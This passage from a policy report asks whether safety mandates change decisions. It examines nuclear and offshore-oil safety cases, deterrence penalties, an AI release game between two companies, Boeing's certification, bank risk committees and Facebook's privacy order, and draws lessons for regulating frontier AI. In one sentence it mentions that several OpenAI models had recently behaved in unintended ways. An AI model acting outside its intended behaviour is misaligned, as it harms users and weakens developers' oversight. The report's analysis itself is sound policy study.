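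The new rules centred on the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular place. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that the British nuclear industry had formally introduced safety cases in 1965. Under the older rules, an inspector checked a platform against a list of fixed requirements. The new rules set goals, and the operator had to show how its own platform met them.

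Regulations of 1992 made a safety case a condition of operating. Each operator had to identify the hazards that could cause a major accident, show that it had reduced the risks as far as was reasonably practicable, and describe how its managers would control them. It also had to provide a refuge where workers could survive a fire until they escaped. The regulator then accepted the case or sent it back. After November 1995, no existing platform could lawfully operate without an accepted case.

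This change meets the test for decision rights more clearly than the nuclear one. Before 1992 a platform could run unless an inspector found a reason to stop it. Afterwards, the regulator first had to accept the operator's reasons for thinking it was safe. The purpose of the oversight also changed, because the new regulator did not have to weigh safety against production.

The accident record is good but uneven. By 2010 the Health and Safety Executive had reported three consecutive years without a death in the offshore activities it regulated, although 17 people died in the latest of those years in air and sea transport, which it did not regulate. Major and significant oil and gas leaks, which can lead to another Piper Alpha, rose from 61 to 85 in the same year. Between 2004 and 2007 the regulator inspected nearly 100 installations and found that the upkeep of safety-critical equipment varied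 widely, so an accepted safety case evidently did not guarantee good maintenance.

Feakins and colleagues describe what safety engineers call "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what its writers already believed. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing 14 people, soon after contractors had completed a safety case for the fleet. The official review found that the contractors had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. Their safety case was decoupled from the aircraft's actual safety, although safety-case requirements had helped to change the North Sea oil industry.

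### Whether accidents would have fallen anyway

Neither industry offers a clean comparison. Every American utility with a nuclear plant joined INPO, so no group of similar plants went without it. Operators were also gaining experience, and owners had commercial reasons to keep reactors running, particularly after electricity deregulation in the 1990s. These explanations fit the output figures fairly well, since most of the rise came more than eight years after INPO opened. The steep fall in scrams during the 1980s fits better with INPO having had an effect. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) cites 1998 research from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that modelled INPO's effects and attributed fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output to its work. That finding depends on how well the researchers separated INPO's work from everything else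 that changed.

The absence of another meltdown makes it more likely that the risk fell, but cannot prove it. The commissioner whom POGO quotes said in 1985 that the NRC put the chance of another severe accident within 20 years at about 50–50. If the risk had stayed at that level, the country would still have had a one-in-four chance of getting through the 40 years to 2025 without one.

The main difficulty with the British oil case is that the regulator began its detailed record of leaks only in October 1992, on Cullen's recommendation, so nobody can properly compare leaks before and after the reforms. Better equipment and the shock of 167 deaths would probably have prevented some accidents even under the old rules.

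A comparison between countries helps a little. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which investigated the 2010 disaster, found that from 2004 to 2009 the death rate per hour worked was more than four times as high in US waters as in European ones. Many of the same companies worked in both, so their histories and technology are unlikely to explain the whole gap. American rules were more prescriptive, and the agency that enforced them also collected the government's oil revenue. But "European waters" covers several countries with different rules, and deaths of individual workers are a poor guide to the risk of an explosion.

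The cases are also a biased sample, because people study Three Mile Island and Piper Alpha partly for the reforms that followed. NASA is a counterexample. After the *Challenger* shuttle broke up in 1986, NASA created a new safety office and redesigned the faulty part. When *Columbia* broke up in 2003, investigators found many of the same organisational causes, including safety staff who depended on the programmes they were meant to check. NASA had suffered a catastrophe and received a searching public report, but no outside regulator could ground its shuttles.

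### The conditions that the successes shared

The clearest condition these cases share is a regulator that could stop operations and sometimes did. At Peach Bottom, INPO's criticism led to new leadership only after the NRC had closed the reactors. In the North Sea, an operator without an accepted safety case could not produce oil. Davis-Besse shows that this power helps only if the regulator will use it before the damage is certain. The July 2026 attack on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face is one candidate for an AI counterpart to these events. Such a counterpart would be much less likely to have similar effects in a country where no agency could halt a release.

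American utilities also suffered from one another's failures. Devanney, a commentator on nuclear power, argues that the Price-Anderson Act, the federal nuclear liability law, had in effect made every plant an insurer of the others, because all had to contribute if one plant's damages exceeded its own insurance. He may overstate how much the law alone mattered. In 1979 each reactor's share was limited to $5 million per accident, far less than a utility would lose if the public turned against nuclear power and the government closed its plant. Either way, careful utilities had good reason to put pressure on careless ones. Wolak and Taylor, who compare risk regulation in nuclear power and finance, count INPO's thorough monitoring and strong incentives among the reasons for the nuclear industry's relative success.

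Oil companies were less exposed to each other's accidents. Piper Alpha did not threaten to end production in the North Sea, and other operators did not have to pay Occidental's claims. The British reforms therefore relied more on the regulator. This suggests that shared exposure helps but that a strong enough mandate can work without much of it. The American commission on Deepwater Horizon still thought the oil industry should set up a private body to develop and enforce safety standards, and it invited Ellis to explain how INPO worked.

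Both industries could also learn from small failures. Scrams and gas leaks happen often enough to track, are related to the catastrophes everyone fears, and cost the company money. Jeff Place, an INPO executive, told Camacho that recovering from a simple scram costs about $10 million. Much of the safety work therefore also protected profits, though not at Davis-Besse in the autumn of 2001. Reactors and oil platforms are also expensive, easy to find and impossible to move to another country, so their owners could not escape the new rules by leaving.

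These conditions can disappear while the institutions remain. Camacho reports that the NRC plans to inspect plants less often, and that its chair, Ho Nieh, justifies this partly by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture. Dozens of new companies, many with founders from Silicon Valley, also want to build reactors. Of the nine in a federal pilot programme, only Natura Resources had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers by April 2026. An adviser to another, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit fully to INPO's framework because the NRC had not yet settled how it would oversee very small reactors. An accident at one of these companies could still damage the established utilities, which would have had no chance to inspect the company first.

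## The case that commercial incentives decide the outcome

If commercial incentives decide the outcome, managers make a product safer when doing so is profitable and cut corners when it is not, so a safety mandate changes their decisions only as far as it changes the profit from each option. A company's history and formal structure matter much less. Managers will find a way around a committee that blocks the more profitable option, whether that is a careful launch or a rushed one. Companies with different histories should therefore behave alike when they face the same costs, and an old company should change quickly once its costs change.

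### When breaking a rule pays

The economist Gary Becker applied this reasoning to crime in 1968. A company considering breaking a rule compares its gain with the expected penalty, which is the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty, and complies if the expected penalty is larger. Suppose Harrow would gain $20 million by skipping its last month of tests, the regulator has a 20% chance of finding out, and the penalty is $50 million. The expected penalty is $10 million, so Harrow skips the tests. To change Harrow's decision, legislators could raise the penalty above $100 million, or the regulator could hire enough inspectors to raise the chance of detection above 40%.

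Watson, who studies surprise inspections by the US workplace safety agency, notes that some firms would rather risk fines than bear the cost of complying.

Fines for AI companies look small beside their revenue. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, sets a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, according to *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), a Hindustan Times reprint of a Wall Street Journal report. At that rate, OpenAI takes in $1 million about every ten and a half minutes.

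The figure is approximate because annualized revenue projects recent sales over a whole year. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations* (2026) reports that the media had put OpenAI's annualized revenue at $70 billion in September, apparently because they counted sales through partners in full. At $70 billion, the fine would equal seven and a half minutes of revenue.

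OpenAI also spends more than it earns, so its revenue is not profit. Comparing the maximum fine with that revenue shows that one fine could not threaten the company's survival. It does not show that breaking the law would be profitable, because that depends on what the company would gain from the particular violation. Publishing a required document might cost a few hundred thousand dollars in staff time, and a regulator would easily notice if it were missing, so a $1 million fine could be enough to deter the company from withholding it.

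Delaying a launch is much more expensive. Suppose a new model would raise a $50 billion business's annual sales by 5%, and half of the extra revenue would remain after computing costs. A month's delay would then cost about $104 million. Even if the company were certain to be caught, a single fine would equal only about 1% of its gain from launching on time. A court that counted the launch as a hundred separate violations could take back nearly all of that gain.

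The total penalty can include much more than the fine:

- Injunctions: a court may be able to order the company to withdraw a model. If the order stopped all sales for a month, a company with $50 billion in annual revenue would lose about $4.2 billion of it.
- Liability: people whom the model harmed can sue for damages, and proof that the company broke a safety law may help them win.
- Lost contracts: banks, hospitals and governments may refuse to buy from a supplier that a regulator has found in breach.
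- Investor disclosure: a company that sells shares to the public has to disclose important risks, and shareholders may sue if its statements about safety prove false.

A 10% chance of that month-long halt would cost the company $420 million in expected revenue, far more than it would gain by launching a month early. The statutory maximum is therefore a poor guide to whether a law will deter anyone. Deterrence depends more on whether a regulator or court can stop sales, and whether managers believe it would.

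Penalties are least effective against the largest harms, because a company cannot pay more than it owns. If a company worth $10 billion causes $500 billion of damage, its shareholders bear at most 2% of the loss. Even a rational company in that position would spend too little on preventing a catastrophe, and a larger fine would not help.

### Why companies may want a law that restrains them

The calculation so far leaves out competitors. Suppose Harrow and a rival, Calder, have each finished a model and must decide separately whether to delay its release for more tests. Each cell lists Harrow's payoff first and Calder's second.

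| | Calder delays | Calder releases now |
|---|---|---|
| Harrow delays | 4, 4 | 1, 6 |
| Harrow releases now | 6, 1 | 3, 3 |

If Calder delays, Harrow earns 6 by releasing now and 4 by delaying. If Calder releases now, Harrow earns 3 by releasing now and 1 by delaying. Either way, Harrow earns more by releasing now, and the same is true for Calder. So both release now and earn 3 each, although each would have earned 4 if both had delayed. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

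Suppose that a law imposes an expected penalty on any company that does not delay. Releasing now gains a company 2 whatever its rival does (6 minus 4, or 3 minus 1), so any expected penalty above 2 makes delay the best choice for both. With an expected penalty of 2.5, Harrow would earn 3.5 by releasing now if Calder delayed and 0.5 if Calder also released, compared with 4 and 1 for delaying. Both companies therefore delay, neither pays a penalty, and each earns 4 instead of 3, which gives them a commercial reason to want the law even if neither cares about safety.

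But the law must be strict enough and cover both companies. If the regulator catches only one offender in four, the penalty must exceed 8, which is more than either company could earn from its launch. If the law covers Harrow but not Calder, Harrow delays, Calder releases now, and Harrow earns 1 instead of the 3 it would have earned without the law. The same managers could therefore sincerely support a national law and oppose one that left out their main competitor.

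People at the AI companies describe their position in similar terms. Financial Express' *Anthropic CEO, tech leaders signal 'real AI risk'* reported in July 2026 that 1,293 employees of frontier AI companies had signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories wrote that each company and country was under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to make a shared slowdown possible. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) made the comparison with game theory explicit. Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported that in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the companies to agree, with the government's help, on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress.

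Whether these companies are in a prisoner's dilemma depends on how much they would lose in a disaster. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) used a race in which the unsafe choice earns more in every round. If both players always choose safety, each can expect a total of 59. If both always choose the unsafe option, each can expect 68 multiplied by the chance of keeping its winnings, which the accumulated risk can wipe out. Mutual safety is better for them only if the chance of losing everything exceeds about 13%. Below that level, both players prefer a race, and neither has a selfish reason to want a law. AI companies that expect the public to bear most of the damage may be in this position.

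Two rivals can sometimes restrain each other without a law if they compete repeatedly. Suppose Calder delays its models as long as Harrow does, but never delays again once Harrow releases one early. By releasing early, Harrow gains 2 immediately and loses 1 in every later round. The future losses outweigh the gain if Harrow values each round's payoff at more than two-thirds of the previous round's. But Calder must be able to see what Harrow is doing, and a race that one company might win outright may not last many rounds.

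*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-seeking firms that choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Whenever the leading firm's capabilities exceed what safety research can handle, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. The paper mainly studies stable outcomes in which each firm responds to current positions and not to past conduct. Among these, racing is the only stable outcome when the danger is low, restraint is the only one when it is high, and either can persist in between. Restraint is easier to sustain when safety research moves faster and firms care more about the future. It is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for a time, because a firm that secretly speeds up can build a longer lead before its rival reacts. A law that only required companies to disclose their internal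 capabilities could therefore slow a race, even if it gave nobody the power to stop a release.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, modelled a race between three companies from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If the companies race, they take 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. A common rule chosen to maximise their combined earnings would extend this to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe to about 4%. If only one company slows down, its rivals slow only part of the way and most of the benefit is lost. Requiring every company to spend a quarter of its computing on safety, while still allowing them to race, lowers the chance of catastrophe only to about 54%.

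Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so they are assumptions, not estimates. He also ran the model with a 25% chance of catastrophe and found that the contest for commercial leadership still explained much of the racing. The comparison between policies is more useful than the absolute figures. In the model, mandates that add safety work help, but they don't reduce what companies gain from going faster. Six AI and chip companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. It provides for safety controls and audits but has no penalties and no limit on speed, so Gan expects it not to slow the race.

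### What happened when nuclear plants had to compete

American nuclear power is a rare case in which owners' incentives changed while the plants and most of their equipment stayed the same. Utilities originally sold electricity at prices that regulators set to cover their costs, so they lost relatively little when a reactor stood idle. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, about half of the country's reactors passed to independent producers that sold power at market prices, which made an idle reactor very costly. At $40 per megawatt-hour, for example, a one-gigawatt reactor that shuts down loses almost $1 million in sales every day, while its owner saves little on fuel.

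Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money. Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared the change in safety at the reactors that utilities sold with the change over the same period at those they kept. Both groups had the same federal regulator and the same inspections by INPO, the industry's own safety body, so industry-wide improvements should not affect the comparison. She looked at fires, workers' exposure to radiation, serious enforcement actions by the regulator, and unplanned power changes that indicate a malfunction.

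All four fell at the sold reactors relative to the others, although the estimates were imprecise because such events are rare. Output rose at the same time. *Unbundling the Atom* (Benson 2019) reports that earlier work by Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found a 10% increase relative to the reactors that utilities kept. The increase was worth about $2.5 billion in revenue, and higher costs offset only about 14% of that. The owners seem to have found that careful maintenance helped keep reactors running.

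The improvement in safety is less certain than the improvement in output. In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety* (2019), Lei and Tsai corrected what they considered errors of method and data, and found a much smaller effect on emergency shutdowns, which was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman replied in *Comment* (2019). The two sides disagree about how much safety improved, and neither found that competition had made it worse. This is evidence against the assumption that profit and safety always conflict, but weak support for the larger claim that incentives explain most of an organisation's safety record.

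Hausman (2014) qualified her finding in a summary for a London School of Economics blog, arguing that the mechanism relied on a strong regulator able to shut down unsafe plants. Without that threat, an owner could have kept a possibly unsafe reactor running and collected the revenue. She added that nobody can directly measure the risk of a catastrophe, that owners' liability for one is limited, and that a plant close to retirement has less future profit to protect. At Davis-Besse in 2001, the regulator had the power to order a shutdown but let the owner postpone it.

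Other research on reactors also suggests that profit works alongside regulation rather than replacing it. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) found that American reactors whose licensing reviews were 10% longer later had about 4% fewer reportable safety events. When Benson extended the study of output to 38 countries, he found large gains from market reform in the United States and Canada but small gains or none elsewhere. A strictly economic account has to explain this variation by differences in who kept the extra profit. Benson hypothesises that reforms work best when a plant's owner keeps the additional revenue and any savings.

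### Boeing and the inspectors it paid

A reactor's owner loses money within hours of a malfunction, but an aircraft maker earns money when it delivers an aircraft, and a design flaw may not show for years. Boeing also employed many of the people who decided whether its aircraft met the rules.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets safety standards but delegates much of the checking to manufacturers. At Boeing, a special unit of engineers and inspectors acts on the agency's behalf, but the company pays them. The FAA could hardly do all the checking itself. It has about 400 certification engineers, while Boeing has more than 40,000 engineers, according to *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX*, a View from the Wing blog post that defends delegation.

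Boeing developed the 737 MAX in the 2010s to compete with a more fuel-efficient aircraft from Airbus. It wanted airlines to switch their pilots from older 737s without expensive simulator training, and had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if its pilots needed that training. Boeing therefore had a strong reason to play down a new flight-control system, MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down. Faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

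The crashes are hard to reconcile with the economic view. American regulators kept the MAX out of service for 20 months, and the crisis cost Boeing about $20 billion, far more than it could have saved on training. If its managers had weighed that loss accurately, they would have redesigned the system. But a penalty can only influence people who expect it, and the managers, who could count the benefits of an easy certification, seem to have given little weight to the chance of a disaster that would stop all sales. Delegation made this error easier to make, because the engineers who might have objected worked for the company that wanted approval.

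Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020. The act prohibited supervisors at aircraft makers from interfering with employees who do the FAA's work. It also ordered an expert review of how manufacturers used their delegated powers. The panel's final report, the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*, appeared in February 2024.

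The review panel described a "disconnect" on safety between Boeing's senior managers and its workers, Koenig (2024) reported for the Associated Press. Employees who checked the company's aircraft doubted that they could raise problems without retaliation, and constant changes to training and procedures had confused staff. Boeing had reorganised the delegated unit to make it more independent, and the panel thought this had reduced opportunities for interference. But the company could still punish the unit's members through their pay and their ranking for furloughs, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes* (2024). They therefore still had a financial incentive to stay quiet. The panel made 53 recommendations, 44 of them to Boeing alone, and the FAA accepted them all (*Review Panel's Final Report on Organization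 Designation Authorizations (ODA)*, 2024).

The FAA could directly apply the measures that cost Boeing most. It took back the right to issue airworthiness certificates, the final approval before delivery, for new MAX aircraft in 2019 and for the larger 787 in 2022. Officials tried to return this right in August 2023. View from the Wing recounts that the government's inspector general later found they had used no objective criteria and that 737 inspections had been turning up more problems. In January 2024 a panel the size of a door blew out of a MAX in flight, and the FAA then capped 737 MAX production, which limited Boeing's income until it could show better work. Claims Journal's *FAA Letting Boeing Resume Clearing 737, 787 Jets to Fly* (2026) describes the later progress on quality as crucial to raising output and repairing the company's finances.

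The FAA let Boeing issue certificates for some aircraft again from September 2025, with the company and the agency issuing them in alternate weeks (FAA, 2025). This arrangement also worked as a test, since both sets of inspectors were judging the output of the same factories. After eight months, the agency had found comparable production quality in Boeing's weeks and its own. It therefore gave Boeing back the right to certify all new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft from 20 July 2026, though government inspectors still monitor production (FAA, 2026).

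For more than six years, the government had to sign off on MAX aircraft before Boeing could deliver them, at first for every aircraft and later only in alternate weeks. This fundamentally changed decision rights, because outsiders could hold back a finished aircraft. The old arrangement has since largely returned. An economist would say that its success now depends on whether Boeing's managers still expect a production cap or a grounding if quality slips. The eight months of data cannot settle this, because Boeing knew throughout that the FAA was deciding whether to trust it again.

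### How a growing industry can weaken its regulator

Companies can also respond to an expensive rule by changing the rule. Callander (2025), in *Regulating AI*, describes regulation of a new technology as a race. Policymakers do not yet know what harm the technology will do, and they learn mostly by watching people use it. Meanwhile, the industry grows and gains political power. By the time policymakers know which rules they need, they may no longer be strong enough to impose them.

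In Callander's account, an industry's political influence depends on how many voters work in it or depend on it, how sympathetic the public is, how much money it can spend, and whether its supporters live where elections are close, so market size does not translate directly into political power. He cites as a warning the cryptocurrency industry, which became the largest political contributor in the 2024 American elections. He adds that the first companies to grow can lobby for standards that suit their own technology, which newcomers then have to copy. Politics can thus produce the lock-in that path dependence theorists usually attribute to learning or coordination.

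If the law fixes penalties in dollars, an industry may not need to lobby at all, because the penalties shrink in relative terms as revenue grows. A $1 million fine equal to ten and a half minutes of a company's sales would equal about 20 seconds of sales after five years if revenue doubled every year. Political scientists call this drift, and the industry only has to keep lawmakers from updating the penalties.

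Events in 2026 do not fully fit Callander's theoretical argument. He expected a richer industry to keep regulators away, yet several of the richest AI companies have asked for regulation. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that Amodei argued in June 2026 that the government should be able to block dangerous AI. The release game offers one explanation. A more suspicious one is that large companies want rules that smaller competitors cannot afford to follow. TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* reported that the US vice president said companies "begging" for regulation seemed to him like "a bit of a Trojan horse". Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, objected that a few commercially aligned companies should not write the rules.

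AI Central's opinion piece *Incumbent Advantage* argues that every signatory to the White House accord already operated the controls the accord describes, and that any later law based on those controls would burden only companies that lacked them. The accord also committed the signatories to less than several of them had publicly demanded. TechRadar pointed out in September that no company supporting a slowdown had named a model it would release later as a result.

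The two explanations imply different lobbying. A company that wants to escape a prisoner's dilemma should support rules that burden it too, such as a minimum testing period with a penalty large enough to make its strongest rival comply. If it wants protection from newcomers, it should prefer rules that require paperwork it has already completed. Many companies may want both, and their support for regulation in general is weak evidence of which rules they would accept.

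Callander suggests giving authority over AI to an independent agency before the industry grows stronger, or separating parts of the industry so that money, jobs and public sympathy do not accumulate in the same companies. He concedes that an industry can also capture an agency. Rivalry between companies may help too, because companies that lobby against one another reveal information that a united industry would withhold.

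### When companies comply more than penalties explain

If companies only weighed the likely fines against the cost of complying, they would break the law far more often than they do. The economist Winston Harrington pointed out in 1988 that American regulators rarely inspected factories for pollution and seldom fined the offenders they found, yet most factories seemed to comply most of the time. Some managers presumably obey because they think they should, or because they would be ashamed not to.

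Harrington's own explanation stayed closer to economics. A regulator with few inspectors can watch known offenders much more closely and punish them more severely the next time. A factory that commits a first violation then loses its good standing as well as paying the fine. In *Escalation of Scrutiny*, Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer estimated the value of this approach for American air pollution, using a model of how plants decide when to invest in cleaner equipment. They calculated that if regulators stopped treating repeat offenders more harshly but collected the same total in fines, pollution damage would rise by 164%. Regulators would have to collect about six times as much in fines to prevent that increase. The expected penalty therefore explains part of the otherwise unexplained compliance once it includes what happens after the first offence.

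Other cases are harder to settle. In 2026 OpenAI cancelled the planned launch of a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after deciding that it did not meet safety standards, according to Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* (2026). A $1 million fine could hardly explain the decision. OpenAI's managers may have thought the model too dangerous to sell, but they also had commercial reasons to cancel it. Several of the company's models had recently behaved in unintended ways, a stock market listing was in prospect, and another incident could have driven away customers and brought lawsuits.

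Economists can make their theory fit every such case by adding reputation, staff morale or the managers' own consciences to the list of gains and penalties, but the theory would then predict nothing. To avoid this, they have to write down the list before observing what the company does, or find a case in which the gains and penalties changed but the company's history did not, as Hausman tried to do.

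AI companies may be another such case, because they face very different penalties in different places. Under the EU AI Act, developers of general-purpose models can be fined up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover. For a company with $50 billion in turnover, that is $1.5 billion, compared with California's maximum of $1 million for a single violation. If penalties decide the outcome, a company should take more care over a European duty than over a similar Californian one, even though its board, founders and habits are the same in both places. If it treats the two alike, penalties may matter less than economists think. But it might do so only because a single worldwide procedure is cheaper to run, so a fair test would use duties that it can easily carry out separately in each place.

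## Whether mandated committees, safety officers and audits change decisions

A law can require an organisation to set up a risk committee, appoint a safety officer or admit an auditor. Theorists of path dependence and decoupling would expect this to change little, though for different reasons. Scholars of layering would expect a weak committee to gain influence over many years, and economists would expect it to matter only if it changed what managers stood to gain or lose. It is hard to tell who is right by comparing organisations that have such bodies with those that don't, because they also differ in other ways. For example, a bank may have both a risk committee and few bad loans because its directors are cautious. The most useful studies therefore compare organisations that a law or a lottery treated differently.

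### Committees and officers inside the organisation

After the financial crisis of 2008, Congress blamed bank directors for failing to control risk. The Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010 required publicly traded American banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a board risk committee. The rules that followed also required banks with at least $50 billion to appoint a chief risk officer. The committee must report directly to the board, meet at least quarterly and keep records of its decisions, according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2023). An independent director must chair it. Banks had until 2015 to comply.

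*Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) followed 94 banks from 2005 to 2015. Of these, 52 were above the $10 billion threshold in both 2010 and 2014. The study compared the 38 of these that already had a risk committee when the law passed with the 14 that had to create one. Its main measure of risk was the daily volatility of a bank's share price. It also measured tail risk, the average loss on the worst 5% of trading days each year.

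Volatility fell in both groups as the crisis passed, from 2.6% to 1.7% at the banks that had to create a committee and from 2.9% to 1.6% at those that already had one. After the researchers controlled for size, capital, lending and other features, the new committees had no significant effect on volatility or tail risk. Risk also did not differ between banks just above and just below the $10 billion threshold. Banks wrote about risk far more often in their filings, but the increase was about as large at banks that already had committees.

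The evidence on chief risk officers is much thinner, because only four banks had to appoint one. Volatility at those four rose relative to the 19 banks that already had a risk officer, but this difference disappeared when the researchers left out 2008 and 2009. The later published version, *Impact of risk oversight functions on bank risk*, also found no evidence that either the committees or the officers changed bank risk.

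Fourteen banks are too few to rule out a modest benefit. The published estimate for tail risk implies a margin of error from a fall of about 11% to a rise of about 33%, relative to the median bank. One measure does suggest a benefit. The estimated chance that a bank would default within a year fell by about 0.2 percentage points more at banks that had to create a committee, against a median of 0.4%. Balasubramanyan and colleagues conclude that this effect disappears when they exclude the crisis years, but their table still shows it for one of their two definitions of a committee.

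The comparison also doesn't show how a committee affects banks that wanted one. LeBow College of Business' *Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (2023), a summary of the research, suggests that the banks likely to benefit may have had a committee before the law required it. The other 14 may have judged, perhaps correctly, that a committee would add little.

Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues (2022) argue that a risk committee can be valuable to shareholders even when it does not reduce risk, so lower volatility may be the wrong thing to look for. Directors who trust the bank's risk figures may reasonably let it take more risk. Three of the four authors have business ties to the industry. One of them interviewed committee chairs in 2017, who described frequent direct contact with their chief risk officers. This suggests the committees were not just for show. But the chairs also reported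 spending about half their meeting time on regulatory matters and seldom disagreeing with management over risk policy.

A bank's risk committee can serve shareholders and still leave the public exposed, because shareholders keep the profits from a risky bet while the government may cover the worst losses. Wishnick argues in *The Federal Reserve's Risk Committee Regime* that the Federal Reserve, which supervises these banks, never dealt with this conflict. It did not give the committees an explicit duty to protect the public from bank failures, tie their members' pay to safety, or penalise members who knowingly let the bank break its own risk limits. The law created a new body without changing the purpose it had to serve, so the change was marginal by the definition used here.

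Individual failures fit this account. Bank Director's *Do Risk Committees and Chief Risk Officers Make Banks Safer* (2012) pointed out that JPMorgan Chase had both a risk committee and a chief risk officer when it lost $6 billion on trades in 2012. According to Wishnick, the risk committee at Silicon Valley Bank, which collapsed in 2023, tolerated breaches of internal limits and approved transactions that left the bank more exposed to rising interest rates. These cases show that committees can fail, but not how often they succeed, because nobody reports the losses they prevent.

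On balance, the bank evidence supports the expectation of decoupling, though it cannot show which type occurred. Some banks may have ignored their new committees, while others may have listened to committees that could not recognise the important risks. The evidence also weakens the idea that a crisis followed by a mandate is enough to change an organisation. Dodd-Frank followed the worst financial crisis in decades, but its committee requirement left managers in charge of the major decisions.

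Internal structures seem to have achieved more in American employment. In *Best Practices or Best Guesses* (2006), Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly studied 708 private workplaces between 1971 and 2002, combining federal figures on each workforce with a survey of when employers adopted diversity programmes. Some programmes made a person or group responsible for progress, through a diversity manager, a committee or a written plan with goals. Others trained managers to recognise bias or evaluated them on diversity, and a third type offered mentoring and networks.

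Assigning responsibility for diversity led to the broadest increases in the shares of white women, Black women and Black men in management. Mentoring and networks had modest effects. Training and evaluation did the least, though they worked better in workplaces that had put someone in charge of diversity. This may be because a diversity manager notices when a department ignores a programme and can press it to follow through after the training ends.

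Employers chose when to adopt these programmes. Some may have appointed a diversity manager because their leaders had already decided to promote more women, in which case more women would have been promoted anyway. The study is therefore weaker evidence about mandates than the bank study, where the law forced the change. Still, it is hard to reconcile with the view that internal offices are always symbolic.

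Whether mandated overseers change decisions may depend as much on their task as on the structure they work in. A diversity manager can show that a department has made no progress by counting the women in its management each year. A bank's risk committee has no comparable figure for the chance of a collapse. A safety officer at an AI company would usually be closer to the risk committee's position, but could at least count missed tests and unresolved faults.

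### A privacy committee that the founder could not dismiss

Neither study tests what happens when one person controls the organisation. Facebook, now Meta, is such a case because Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of its votes. In 2012 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, ordered the company to run a privacy programme and obtain regular outside assessments of it. According to the FTC's *Commission Order to Show Cause*, the government sued in 2019. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion and accept a stricter order, which a federal court approved in April 2020.

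The new order limited the founder's control to an unusual degree. Facebook had to amend its certificate of incorporation to create a privacy committee of directors who were not officers of the company. JD Supra, a legal news site, explains that shareholders can remove a committee member only for cause and with the support of two-thirds of the outstanding shares. Zuckerberg owns a minority of the shares, so he cannot remove a member alone.

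The order also protected the compliance officers who run the privacy programme. The committee must approve their appointment, and only the committee can remove them, according to the FTC (2019). Zuckerberg and the officers must separately certify every quarter that the programme meets the order's requirements. A false certification exposes them personally to civil and criminal penalties, which gives the chief executive a reason to ask questions he might otherwise leave to others.

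Facebook chooses an outside assessor to check the programme, but the FTC must approve the choice and can remove the assessor. According to the FTC's announcement, as reposted by OfferVault, the assessor must gather and test evidence independently instead of relying mainly on managers' assurances, and must report to the privacy committee every quarter. Facebook must also review the privacy risks of every new or modified product before launch, and share its written reviews with the assessor and Zuckerberg, and with the FTC on request.

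These terms changed who could dismiss the privacy staff and who learned about their work, but they did not let the committee or the assessor stop a launch. Once Facebook had reviewed a product and recorded its reasons, it could release the product even if the assessor thought the review was poor.

In May 2023 the FTC alleged that Facebook had broken the 2020 order. Appel (2023) reported for Compliance Week that the assessor had found "gaps and weaknesses" in the privacy programme, and that the FTC also accused the company of giving app developers access to users' private data as late as mid-2020. The public version of the allegations is heavily redacted, as JD Supra noted, so outsiders cannot judge how serious the gaps were.

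The FTC proposed to close the hole in the 2020 order by barring Meta from releasing any new or modified product until the assessor confirmed in writing that the privacy programme complied with the order and had no material gaps. *FTC Attempts End Run to Ban Meta from Monetizing Minors' Data* (2023), a critical commentary, objected that this would make the assessor "the master of all new launches" at Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. The description is accurate, and giving the assessor this power would be what this report calls a fundamental change in decision rights.

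Meta rejected the allegations. Its *Upholding Our Commitment to Protecting Your Privacy* (2023) said that the programme was working well and that the company would have spent more than $5 billion on it by the end of that year. Spending on that scale shows effort and probably changed something in how engineers worked, but it does not show that users' data became safer. Meta also argued that the agency had no authority to rewrite the order. In the FTC's *Commission Decision Regarding Section 5(b) Modification Authority* (2024), the commissioners found that the agency had the authority to hold such proceedings, but they did not decide whether the allegations were true.

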